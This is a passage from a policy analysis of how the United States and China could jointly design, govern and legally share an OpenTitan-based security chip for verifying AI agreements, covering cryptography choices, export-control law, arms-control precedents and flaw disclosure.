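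The chip should require firmware to carry both an American ECDSA signature and a Chinese SM2 signature. If either signature were enough, an attacker could choose the weaker algorithm. With both required, a secret weakness in one algorithm is not enough to install firmware, which might reassure a government that remembers Dual_EC_DRBG. For reports, the chip could sign the same statement with both algorithms, and each government could check the signature it trusted. Both algorithms normally use a random number when signing, however, so the risk of leaks through signatures would remain.

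### Post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could work out an ECDSA or SM2 private key from the public key. Earl Grey's boot process already guards against this by supporting SLH-DSA alongside ECDSA, but its attestation keys use only ECDSA. A state with such a computer could therefore forge the reports that a verification chip exists to produce, even though it could not forge the firmware. Google plans to use ML-DSA and related methods for both secure boot and attestation in the second generation.

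The firmware on a first-generation chip could add an SLH-DSA signature to each report. Producing each signature requires about two million hash operations, which might take Earl Grey several seconds. That would be fast enough for a tap that reports once an hour.

Post-quantum signatures are also large. An ECDSA or SM2 signature takes 64 bytes, compared with 4,627 for the strongest version of ML-DSA and 7,856 for the version of SLH-DSA that Earl Grey uses. If each government signed the firmware with both a conventional scheme and SLH-DSA, the four signatures would take up about 16 kilobytes, or 3% of half the chip's flash memory.

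China invited proposals for its own post-quantum algorithms in 2025, and a shared chip might have to go into production before China chooses any. SLH-DSA could be an acceptable stopgap because its security depends only on a hash function. Cryptographers could build a version with SM3, which has the same block and output sizes as SHA-256, but the American standard does not include that version and Chinese authorities would have to approve it. The boot ROM cannot be changed after manufacture, so engineers could put the Chinese post-quantum check in ROM_EXT and replace it once China had a standard. The check on ROM_EXT would still depend on the algorithms the two governments had fixed in the ROM.

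## What export-control law allows the two sides to share

To build and maintain a chip together, American and Chinese engineers would have to exchange designs, answer each other's questions and report flaws. American law lets them share almost anything that is already public. Whether they can share unpublished material depends on what it is, who receives it and sometimes why the recipient needs it.

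Most of the relevant rules are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. They apply to information as well as goods, so an email can be an export. Explaining a controlled design to a Chinese citizen in California can also count, as a "deemed export". BIS also maintains the Entity List of organisations it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Sending them anything the regulations cover usually requires a licence.

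### The American dispute over RISC-V

The foundation that governs RISC-V was based in Delaware. In May 2019 BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, and by March 2020 the foundation had moved to Switzerland, where it became RISC-V International. *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says the foundation moved to avoid possible breaches of American sanctions on Huawei and other Chinese members.

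The move left Washington with few options. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that BIS cannot stop a Swiss organisation from publishing standards or admitting Chinese companies. It can only restrict the Americans who take part.

In 2023 several lawmakers called for such restrictions. Mike Gallagher, then chairman of the House select committee on China, wanted every American person or company to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V, according to The Standard's *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground*. Wccftech's *US Lawmakers Reportedly Moving Towards Blocking RISC-V Access To China* quotes another House Republican, Michael McCaul, who accused the Chinese Communist Party of abusing RISC-V to get around American dominance in chip-design intellectual property. Evertiq also names two senators, the Republican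 Marco Rubio and the Democrat Mark Warner.

That November, members of Gallagher's committee wrote to the Commerce Secretary with similar concerns. The department announced in April 2024 that it was reviewing what RISC-V meant for national security, but it does not seem to have published a result.

Warner raised the issue again in a letter to the head of BIS on 30 September 2025, objecting that Chinese companies made up nearly half of RISC-V International's board and that two of them, Huawei and Phytium, were on the Entity List (Warner 2025). He asked BIS to consider using its power over deemed exports when American companies contribute to projects that listed firms help govern.

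No restriction aimed at RISC-V appears to have followed. Congress has concentrated on AI chips and the machines that make them. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills on these subjects (the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act) to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package, and Eastland mentions no clause on RISC-V.

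Gallagher's proposal would have covered almost any joint work on a shared root of trust, since OpenTitan's Ibex core is a RISC-V processor. Under Warner's, American contributions might need a licence if a listed Chinese company had a leading role in the project. In *Washington's chip reckoning affects Indiana, too*, Indiana state legislator Christopher Judy offers a narrower plan, which would require licences for finished RISC-V chips above a performance threshold and leave the specification alone. A 100 MHz security chip would presumably fall far below any such threshold.

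### Leverage and influence

Warner makes the strongest argument for restriction. A Chinese company that builds processors on American or British instruction sets needs a licence from their owners, and BIS could block that licence. RISC-V needs no such licence, so the United States loses some leverage with each Chinese company that adopts it. Chinese companies give much the same reason for choosing RISC-V, as described earlier, so Warner is right about the motive. In 2023, the lawmakers also feared that Beijing was exploiting American openness to catch up in chips and modernise its military.

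CSIS replies that the standard contains no sensitive intellectual property and that companies don't have to reveal any while developing it. They compete on the processors they build from it and can keep those designs private. This answers the fear of technology transfer but not Warner's point about leverage, because a free standard helps China even if American companies reveal no secrets.

CSET's reply is more persuasive. CSET expects work on the standard to continue without Americans and doubts that their absence would slow Chinese designers much. Meanwhile, American start-ups might move abroad, and larger firms might return to proprietary instruction sets and become less competitive. CSET also thought RISC-V was not yet a threat, partly because AI chips mostly used their makers' own instruction sets. That is less reassuring now that Alibaba sells a RISC-V core for AI computing. But if Chinese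 companies already have such products, restricting American engineers today would recover little of the lost leverage.

The Huawei case provides some evidence of how export controls affect standards work. In Federal Register (2024), which explains a later rule, BIS reports that American companies stopped sharing information in international standards bodies because listed companies were present, and that some bodies came to see the United States as a poor place to meet. BIS concluded that losing American influence over standards was a much greater threat than releasing low-level technology. However, much of its evidence came from companies and standards organisations that wanted looser rules, and RISC-V may not follow the same course as telecoms.

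Judy agrees that ordering American engineers out would only speed China up. He would instead bar listed companies from leading RISC-V International, and believes this would work because the organisation depends overwhelmingly on American money and engineers. But of the 24 premier members CSIS counts, 12 are based in China and nine in the United States, so the Chinese members might be able to carry on without the Americans.

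### Why published source code is free

*Part 734* of BIS's export regulations covers everything in the United States and everything of American origin anywhere in the world, but it excludes several categories, including published information and software.

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software counts as published when anyone can obtain it, for example from a public website, and pass it on without restriction. The Entity List applies only to items that the regulations cover, so Huawei can download OpenTitan's public source code as freely as a U.S. user can.

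Encryption software has an extra rule, left over from American efforts in the 1990s to stop strong encryption from spreading abroad. The regulations don't cover a printed book of encryption source code, but posting the same code online can count as an export until the publisher meets the conditions for public release, which BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* describes as an email notification. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* (2020) suggests that only projects with non-standard cryptography may need this step. Sending the email anyway would take little effort.

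China's SM2, SM3 and SM4 algorithms should not count as non-standard cryptography, because they are public and have been adopted in international standards. A secret algorithm that the two governments invented together would count as non-standard.

It isn't obvious whether a chip's RTL is "software" or "technology", the regulations' term for the information needed to develop, produce or use something. The distinction hardly matters for published RTL, which would be free of the regulations immediately as technology and, at worst, after an email as software, since the extra rule applies only to encryption software. The Linux Foundation lists published hardware designs among the things outside the regulations. It has an interest in that reading because it hosts many open-source projects, but the reading fits the text of the regulations.

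The exclusion also helps foreign manufacturers. A foreign product can fall under American export rules if controlled American parts or software make up more than 25% of its value, or 10% for a few destinations. Public encryption source code that has met the notification rule does not count towards this share. A chip that a German or Chinese team builds from OpenTitan's public files therefore does not fall under those rules for that reason alone.

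Foreign encryption technology that incorporates any amount of unpublished American encryption technology falls under American export-control regulations. One confidential design note from an American company could bring a much larger Chinese design document under those regulations, so a joint project should keep such notes out of its shared files.

### Private talks about a public standard

Americans can also share some unpublished information with Chinese engineers while working on a standard. BIS first allowed such exchanges with Huawei in 2019, to protect American participation in 5G. It has widened the permission several times since, and in July 2024 it took qualifying exchanges outside the regulations altogether. An exchange qualifies if it meets three conditions:

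- It serves to develop, revise, interpret, implement or otherwise apply a standard. A standard here is any document that sets out technical characteristics or rules for products, for common and repeated use.
- The information is not on BIS's control list, or is on it only for anti-terrorism reasons, or belongs to certain categories of cryptographic software and technology.
- The standard is published, or the participants intend to publish it.

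The cryptographic categories make this unusually useful for a root of trust. The two governments could write standards for the format of signed reports, the permitted RISC-V instructions and the laboratory tests that every chip must pass. Their engineers could then discuss drafts in private, even with a listed company present. Checking whether products conform to a standard also qualifies, so inspectors might be able to share their findings on a sampled chip.

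It is much less certain that OpenTitan's RTL is itself a standard. The RTL describes a product's technical characteristics in a form that others reuse, and the rule covers work on implementing standards. But if every open design counted as a standard, the exclusion would cover most private engineering help on open hardware, and BIS might not accept that. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* advises participants to document their intention to publish, for example in meeting minutes.

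It is also uncertain whether the law allows the two sides to share information about security flaws. One organisation told BIS that it was missing urgent information about vulnerabilities because of the rules. Another warned that listed companies shut out of standards work might not disclose the flaws they found. BIS acknowledged these concerns. The Linux Foundation reads BIS's response as accepting that flaws in a standard can be discussed, but the rule itself does not mention vulnerabilities.

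### Each step of a shared chip

The table shows how American law applies to the main steps. "Free" means that the American side probably needs no licence, and "licensed" means that it probably does.

| Step | Status | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the RTL | Free | Published material is excluded, though encryption code may need a notification | eCFR; BIS |
| Answering a Chinese engineer's private question | Unclear | Free if the answer is already public or serves a published standard; otherwise it may reveal controlled encryption technology | eCFR; Federal Register |
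| Sharing an unpublished flaw | Unclear | It may count as standards work | Linux Foundation |
| Sharing an unpublished layout | Licensed | It is not public and goes well beyond a standard | Inference from Federal Register |
| Supplying ordinary design software | Free for now | No licence for older processes unless the buyer is listed or has a military role | The 2025 restrictions, since withdrawn |
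| Using a foundry on the Entity List | Licensed | The foundry would need unpublished files from the American side | Federal Register |
| Shipping finished chips to China | Unclear | BIS judges the chip as a new item, even if its source code is public | BIS |

Hua Hong would be an easier foundry to use today than SMIC. It offers the on-chip flash memory that Earl Grey needs. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020, but does not include Hua Hong among the listed companies. The MATCH Act names both, along with Huawei, YMTC and CXMT. As introduced, it would create a presumption against licences for equipment, spare parts and technical support for their factories, and remove the Commerce Department's discretion to make exceptions. The companies could still make a shared chip under the Act, but they might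 struggle to keep their machines running.

China could avoid many of these restrictions by working alone. If a Chinese team used only the public RTL, produced its own layout with Chinese software and had SMIC make the chip, no American would have supplied anything unpublished. American law is therefore a small obstacle to a Chinese copy of OpenTitan, but a much larger one for American engineers who want to help make the copy or inspect it with Chinese colleagues.

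Controls on finished chips depend largely on how the chips use cryptography. The strictest category covers products that keep data confidential, but not those that use cryptography only for signatures and authentication. A monitoring chip that only checks firmware and signs reports might therefore face lighter controls. Earl Grey probably would not, because its software can also use the AES block to encrypt data. Even so, an exception lets American companies send many encryption chips to unlisted Chinese buyers after submitting the chips to BIS for classification.

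### Whether private work is more restricted

The exception for encryption products generally doesn't cover unpublished encryption technology sent to China. So an American company might be able to sell a security chip to a Chinese buyer without a licence, but need one to explain privately how the encryption works. This suggests that the law restricts private joint work more than published source code.

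But some private work is unrestricted. Besides the standards rule, the definition of "published" covers manuscripts, data and algorithms that researchers send to foreign co-authors or journal reviewers, as long as they intend to publish the result. An American and a Chinese researcher could therefore exchange unpublished drafts of a joint paper on Ibex. The regulations also exclude fundamental research, which usually means university research whose results the researchers are free to publish.

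A joint project could also free most of its technical work from export restrictions by doing it in public. If a Chinese engineer asked how the key manager handled an error, an American could post the answer on an open forum. Every change to the source code could go through a public repository.

Publishing would not work for everything. If engineers published a flaw before fixing it, they would also alert attackers. They also cannot publish a layout that contains a foundry's confidential memory blocks. So the law most restricts the parts that are already closed for commercial reasons, which gives the two governments another reason to choose a process whose foundry will publish its files.

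The exclusion for published material applies only to unclassified technology and software. If an American intelligence agency attacked the chip on the project's behalf, as Aarne and Petrie envisage, it might classify the flaws it found, and officials would have to declassify them before anyone could tell the Chinese team. If the agency supplied parts of the design, the State Department's stricter rules on military technology might also apply.

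Export-control law also makes it hard to work with many suitable Chinese partners. Northwestern Polytechnical University, whose researchers found the RISC-V flaw mentioned earlier, is on the Entity List. If the Chinese inspectorate belonged to the armed forces or an intelligence service, additional licence requirements would apply.

The two governments can change much of this themselves. BIS could license the project or write an exception for it without Congress, at least where no statute prevents it. The approval, like an exemption from the purchasing ban, should last as long as the monitoring does.

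### Rules used in trade bargaining

Permission to export can disappear quickly. In late May 2025 the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the main suppliers of chip-design software, that they needed licences to sell it to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade deal. A separate control still covers software for designing the newest type of transistor, but a root of trust built on an older process would not need that software.

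A similar ban midway through a joint project could prevent the Chinese team from repeating the conversion from RTL to layout, unless it had its own working copies of the tools or could finish the design with Chinese or open-source software.

The other episode concerns subsidiaries. On 30 September 2025, the date of Warner's letter, BIS published a rule that extends Entity List restrictions to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that listed owners' stakes are added together, so a company would be covered if one listed firm owned 30% of it and another owned 20%. BIS suspended the rule that November. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) reports that BIS has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027 without changing the rule, which will take effect again after that date unless BIS acts again.

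A Chinese design company could then suddenly become off limits because of its owners. The rule doesn't apply to American subsidiaries, so it would not cover Futurewei, Huawei's American research arm, but Futurewei would still need a licence to send controlled technology to Huawei.

In both cases, Washington used access to technology as leverage in negotiations. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026), the United States agreed to suspend the ownership rule in exchange for China suspending its export restrictions on rare earths. A dispute over minerals could therefore interrupt work on an unrelated chip unless the two governments agree in advance to exempt that work.

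### Chinese and Taiwanese rules

Taiwan could restrict the project too, because the Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the current OpenTitan chip. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted buyers. Its list of core technologies, first published in 2023, includes chip security and post-quantum cryptography, and anyone who illegally passes trade secrets in those fields to China risks a long prison sentence. OpenTitan's public source code is not a trade secret, but Nuvoton's closed noise circuit and tamper sensors might be, so the company would probably want formal permission before showing them to Chinese auditors.

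China's export controls could affect material sent from China to the United States. Since 2020 its catalogue of restricted technologies has included the design of cryptographic chips. A Chinese institute that developed a protected SM4 circuit might need a licence to send the unpublished design to an American partner. Publishing the design may not remove the restriction as clearly as it does in the United States, and the institute would probably ask the authorities first.

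Chinese law is strictest about security flaws. Under rules in force since September 2021, companies must report flaws in their network products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also forbid people in China to give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation other than the product's supplier. A Chinese researcher who found a flaw in the shared chip might therefore have to keep it from the American inspectors while Chinese officials learned of it.

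If a joint project were the chip's official supplier, the researcher might be allowed to report the flaw to it. If the project then told both governments at the same time, neither would have a head start in exploiting the flaw. But a Chinese company in the project might still have its own duty to inform the ministry, so Beijing would probably have to write an exemption into the agreement.

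## Who would govern a shared design, and what earlier joint hardware shows

Somebody has to decide what goes into a shared chip and who may change it later. RISC-V, OpenTitan and Caliptra each have a body that makes these decisions, but none of them gives two governments a way to approve a finished security chip together. Arms control offers some closer models, including a measuring device that a Russian weapons laboratory built to requirements it had agreed with American weapons laboratories.

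### Who decides now

Chinese and American organisations already make decisions together at RISC-V International. A group of engineers from member organisations drafts each specification, freezes the text and opens it to public comment for at least 30 days. The technical committee and board then vote on it. Once the board ratifies an extension, nobody may change what it does, and a member who wants something different has to propose a new extension. Members that pay the highest fees can get board seats, and Chinese companies have gained the large share of seats that Senator Warner objected to.

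RISC-V International's standards process has kept engineers from both countries working together through years of sanctions. But it produces a written standard and doesn't judge whether a chip can keep its keys from an attacker with a laser. Its members can also avoid many disputes because a company that loses an argument can add its own instructions, which two governments relying on the same chip could not do.

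OpenTitan has procedures closer to what a joint audit would need. lowRISC, based in Cambridge, England, runs the project with its partners. Anyone can propose a change to the source code, but a "committer", a contributor with the right to alter the repository, must review and accept it. Larger proposals go to a technical committee. Each hardware block has separate grades for its design and testing, and engineers must complete a checklist before raising either grade.

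The Chinese government would object more to who runs these procedures than to the procedures themselves. No organisation from mainland China is a partner, lowRISC has to obey British law, and the partners want to sell or use the chip on a commercial schedule.

Caliptra's four American founders largely control its decisions, and its host, the CHIPS Alliance, is part of the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit. American sanctions can therefore affect who takes part. In October 2024 the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, removed about a dozen Russians from their list of maintainers, citing legal compliance. The Russians could still download the code, but they no longer had an official role in approving changes. Chinese engineers with a role in Caliptra could lose it as quickly as the Russians lost theirs.

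### The nearest precedents

Rival states have several times come fairly close to sharing the design of a verification device.

| Case | Who designed and built the equipment | Who checked it | Use in a binding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | American and Russian laboratories, working with international inspectors | All three parties, through joint technical work and demonstrations | None |
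| AVNG, demonstrated in 2009 | A Russian laboratory, to joint requirements | Russian and American specialists | None |
| UK–Norway information barrier, from 2007 | Laboratories in both countries | Both countries, in tests and exercises | None |
| Equipment shared by nuclear inspectorates | Mostly outside suppliers, to the inspectorates' requirements | The inspectorates | Yes |
| Moscow–Washington hotline, 1963 | A Norwegian company made the cipher machines | Each government | Yes, but only for sending messages |

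The Trilateral Initiative brought together the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the world's main nuclear inspectorate. They wanted to let inspectors confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons was not going back into new ones. The details of the plutonium parts were secret, so inspectors could not simply measure them and read the results.

The three parties chose an information barrier, like the one Kütt and Glaser later built from an old Apple computer. It would give yes-or-no answers on whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium had the mix of isotopes found in weapons, and whether it weighed more than an agreed minimum. Lawyers drafted a model agreement to go with the equipment, but neither country signed one. By 2002 both countries had new presidents, and the three parties declared the work complete and stopped.

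American and Russian laboratories kept working on the hardware. The Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov built the AVNG, a system named for the neutrons and gamma rays it measures. In June 2009 the laboratory demonstrated it to an American and Russian audience, using several multi-kilogram plutonium sources.

In secure mode, the AVNG showed only red and green lights. In open mode, specialists measured unclassified plutonium and saw all the data, so they could check that the lights were correct. A shared chip could have a similar open mode, in which both sides fed it dummy traffic and watched everything it did. But the test would prove little if the chip could detect which mode it was in, because a hidden circuit could stay inactive until real use began.

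The AVNG worked in the demonstration, but the initiative it was meant to serve had ended seven years earlier. The device was also hard for the Americans to trust, because they had helped write the requirements but the Russians had built it and kept it in a closed city.

Britain and Norway tried designing a device together from the start. Their engineers agreed on an information barrier with simple electronics that both sides could understand. The two countries also rehearsed dismantling a warhead. In the main exercise, in 2009, Norway played a country with nuclear weapons and Britain played the inspectors. They used radioactive cobalt in place of the weapon material because the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits what Britain may reveal to a country without such weapons.

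The exercise exposed a problem that a monitoring chip would also raise. Once a device has measured something secret, the host does not want inspectors to take it away, but the inspectors want to examine it because the host has had access to it. Making several copies helps, because the inspectors can choose one at random to use and another to take apart. Britain and Norway are allies, however, so their project is weak evidence that two rivals could design a device together.

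Inspectorates have gone further by sharing equipment under agreements in force. The IAEA shares some of its equipment with Euratom, the European nuclear authority, and with ABACC, which Argentina and Brazil created in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities. Some of the IAEA's newer surveillance cameras sign and encrypt each picture inside a housing that detects tampering, so they already do much of what a root of trust would do in a network tap. But the inspectorates choose the design, and a camera pointed at a spent fuel pool collects far less information worth stealing than a tap on an AI company's cables would.

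China takes part in a similar system, the worldwide network of monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty has never entered into force, but the organisation preparing for it sets the requirements for the stations and certifies each one. The host country runs the station, and equipment there signs the data so that other members can detect changes. China hosts certified stations, so it already allows instruments on its soil to send signed data abroad under requirements it helped to set.

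The closest precedent for shared cryptographic hardware is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963. Both ends used a commercial cipher machine from a Norwegian company, so neither government had to reveal its own designs. The machine combined each message with random characters from a paper tape. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and delivered copies through its embassy. The machine's design could be public because secrecy depended on the tapes, much as secrecy on a shared chip would depend on its keys.

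Rivals have designed verification hardware to joint requirements, and states have relied on shared equipment in binding agreements. But none of these cases combines joint design with binding use in a device that handles a rival's secrets for years.

Scher and Thiergart think effective verification could be a catalyst for agreements on AI, as it has been in other fields, but the American–Russian work shows that good hardware does not guarantee an agreement. The AVNG was ready, and no agreement followed. Still, governments that wait for a treaty before starting on a chip would probably have to wait years more for the chip.

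### The laboratory exchange of the 1990s

American and Chinese weapons scientists have worked together before. In the mid-1990s, the three American nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, began a formal exchange with Chinese counterparts, including the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons.

The scientists avoided weapon design and held workshops on detecting nuclear tests and protecting nuclear material from theft. In 1998 they set up a joint demonstration of modern equipment for guarding and accounting for nuclear material at a nuclear research institute in Beijing. This was an engineering project, but each country could use what it learned at its own sites without relying on the other's reports or trusting a shared device.

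The exchange collapsed within a year. In May 1999, a congressional committee under Representative Christopher Cox published findings accusing China of stealing American nuclear weapon secrets. The best-known alleged theft, of information about the W88 warhead, probably dated from before the exchange, but contact between the laboratories became politically impossible in Washington. NATO also bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that May, and China suspended arms-control talks with the United States.

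Some of the work later resumed through civilian agencies. They held another demonstration in Beijing in 2005, and in 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre there, which China built and the United States helped to equip.

A joint chip project would probably attract the same suspicion. Its best engineers would be people who know how to break security chips, and each country's counter-intelligence service would wonder what else they discussed. Working in public would help, because nobody could accuse a Chinese engineer of stealing RTL that anyone can download, and it also reduces the need for export licences. The closed parts of the chip would not have this protection, so the two governments might want separate teams for those, with a written record of everything the teams exchanged.

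### Rules for a design with two owners

The two governments could copy OpenTitan at an agreed point and govern only their copy. They would not need control of the original, which lowRISC and its partners would keep developing. Companies often do this with open-source software when they need a version that stays the same for years.

Aarne and Petrie expect flexHEGs to need an international body. It would quickly adopt a "better-than-nothing" interim standard based on existing technology, then work on a permanent one. A copy of OpenTitan could be that interim standard. In their plan, the body would also oversee factories and keep a register of AI chips and data centres, with staff who come from the member states or work under their supervision. A body responsible for only one small chip could be much smaller.

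Auditors cannot finish checking a design that keeps changing. OpenTitan's engineers froze Earl Grey's RTL before tapeout, but a shared chip would need a broader freeze that also covered the tests, the boot ROM, the build scripts and the exact versions of the design software. The freeze would later have to include each factory's layout.

Git, the system that stores OpenTitan's source code, makes it easy to confirm that both sides have the same version. For each new version it calculates

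*identifier = hash(contents of all files, identifier of the previous version, author, date and comment)*

If the latest identifier is the same in both governments' copies, the files and their whole history are the same. Git has traditionally used the hash function SHA-1 to compute these identifiers. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so the shared copy should use Git's newer SHA-256 option.

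Freezing a design also preserves its mistakes. Chip companies publish lists of known faults and workarounds, and a shared chip would need such a list from the first day.

Both governments should have to approve every change, and the existing version should stay in use if they disagree. Aarne and Petrie discuss supermajorities as an alternative to consensus, but with only two members, any majority is unanimous. A third country with an equal vote could side with one rival to change a chip inside the other's data centres, which neither government is likely to accept. A neutral country could more safely settle narrow factual questions, such as whether a reported flaw is real.

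As with firmware, a government could use its veto to keep a flaw that it benefits from. Hardware takes years to replace, so the two governments should start designing the second generation as soon as they have frozen the first. Otherwise, they could discover a serious flaw before anyone has begun work on a replacement.

**A release procedure.** Suppose an engineer wants to simplify the alert handler, which decides how the chip responds to signs of tampering. The change might go through these steps:

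1. The engineer publishes the new code with a written reason for the change and the alternatives considered.
2. Each government's team reviews it, repeats the tests and proofs that it affects, and lists its objections.
3. The engineer answers every objection in writing. The answers stay with the source code, so that auditors who join ten years later can see why the design looks as it does.
4. Both teams build the new version and compare identifiers.
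5. An official from each government signs the identifier. The factory accepts only files that match a release with both signatures.

OpenTitan's checklists could be a starting point for the second step. The third step would be tedious, but it would produce the written justifications that Aarne and Petrie call for in their review.

OpenTitan's licence lets anyone fork the design, meaning copy it and develop it separately. Neither government could take the existing source code away from the other, so China would have the security of supply that it wants from RISC-V. A fork could also be useful to the shared design. Chinese engineers could add a protected SM4 circuit to their own version, test it for a year and then propose it for the shared one.

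If somebody presented a forked chip as the approved one, the governments' lists of public keys should expose it. The shared chip would also need its own name, because lowRISC owns the OpenTitan trademark and the licence does not grant the right to use it.

Leaving the agreement is a bigger problem than forking the design. Arms-control treaties usually require members to give notice before withdrawing, such as three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and six under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. A notice period for a shared chip should be long enough for the remaining side to arrange inspections. The departing government should also have to disclose every flaw it knows about, because other countries might still be using the chips, but nobody could confirm that it had disclosed them all.

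### Flaws that a government would rather keep

A joint body could receive reports of flaws and pass them to both governments at once, but each country already has a system that makes this harder.

An early case tested China's rule that companies must report flaws to the industry ministry within two days. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company found a severe flaw in Log4j, open-source software that runs on a huge number of servers. The company told the American foundation that maintains the software, as researchers normally do. The ministry then suspended the company for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats, because it had not reported the flaw to the ministry promptly. Other Chinese companies almost certainly took the suspension as a warning. The ministry also passes reports to other state bodies, so Chinese intelligence agencies might learn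 of a flaw before anyone has repaired it.

The United States doesn't similarly require companies to report flaws to the government first, but its agencies sometimes keep secret the flaws they find themselves. Under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the White House published in 2017, officials from several agencies weigh the benefit of repairing a flaw against its value for spying and other operations. The rules favour disclosure in most cases but allow exceptions, and outsiders can't check individual decisions.

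The danger of keeping a flaw secret became clear that same year. The National Security Agency had kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret, reportedly for more than five years, and had built a tool named EternalBlue to exploit it. Somebody stole the tool and published it. A month later, the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals.

Both governments would be tempted to exploit a flaw in a monitoring chip, so the agreement would need to exempt the chip from each country's usual rules for handling security flaws. American agencies would promise to disclose every flaw they found in it, and China would let its researchers report flaws directly to the joint body.

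The joint body could make flaw reports harder to withhold by publishing a hash of each one on the day it arrived. The hash would reveal nothing about the flaw. Once engineers had repaired the flaw, or after a fixed period such as 90 days, the body could publish the full report, and anyone could use the hash to confirm when it had arrived. For a flaw in the boot ROM, which nobody can repair, the two governments might delay publication until they had replaced the chips.

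Neither government could prove that its intelligence agencies were keeping the promise. The best protection is to have many other people looking for flaws. Aarne and Petrie suggest a programme that gives security researchers randomly chosen devices to attack, and researchers in countries such as Germany would be outside both systems. If they often found flaws that neither government had reported, each side would have reason to doubt the other's honesty, or at least its competence.

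### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue under this arrangement in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired it. Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

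The two governments described the plan in almost the same words but gave it different names. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House on a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again by November, and China's State Council on a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" that would meet in November. 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November. It is unclear whether the meeting took place that day.

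The public agenda is about AI models and incidents. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in the Chinese financial outlet Caixin, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A serious agreement on either subject would raise the question of how each country could check the other's claims. These public accounts do not mention verification hardware, though officials may have discussed it in private.

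The only concrete understanding so far includes no verification. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's account was more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

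Congress is considering security hardware that China would have no say in. The Singaporean newspaper Zaobao reports that lawmakers want exported AI chips to have location tracking (*美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*, 2026). Scher and Thiergart explain that a chip can report its location reliably only if nobody can extract its private key, so location tracking needs a good root of trust. If Congress required tracking, Chinese officials might see signed reports from chips as a tool of American export control. That would make a joint proposal harder for Beijing to accept, even if the joint chip had an open design and China made its own copies.

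The dialogue's link to trade is another risk. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected. AsiaOne reports that tariff cuts and the future of a trade truce would probably have to wait until Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Officials busy with tariffs may have little time for the details of a security chip.

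Engineers could begin in a less official setting. Brookings' *From Geneva* features R. David Edelman, who has spent seven years in an unofficial US–China dialogue on AI and national security. A group like that could invite specialists from both countries to review one published block of OpenTitan and compare findings, without committing either government to anything.

The new incident channel could give the two governments a practical first use for the chip. Each will need to know that a warning came from the other and that nobody changed it on the way. A shared root of trust at each end could hold that government's own keys and sign its messages, as the Norwegian machines and paper tapes once protected the hotline. It would have no connection to any data centre, and if it failed, the governments could still telephone each other.
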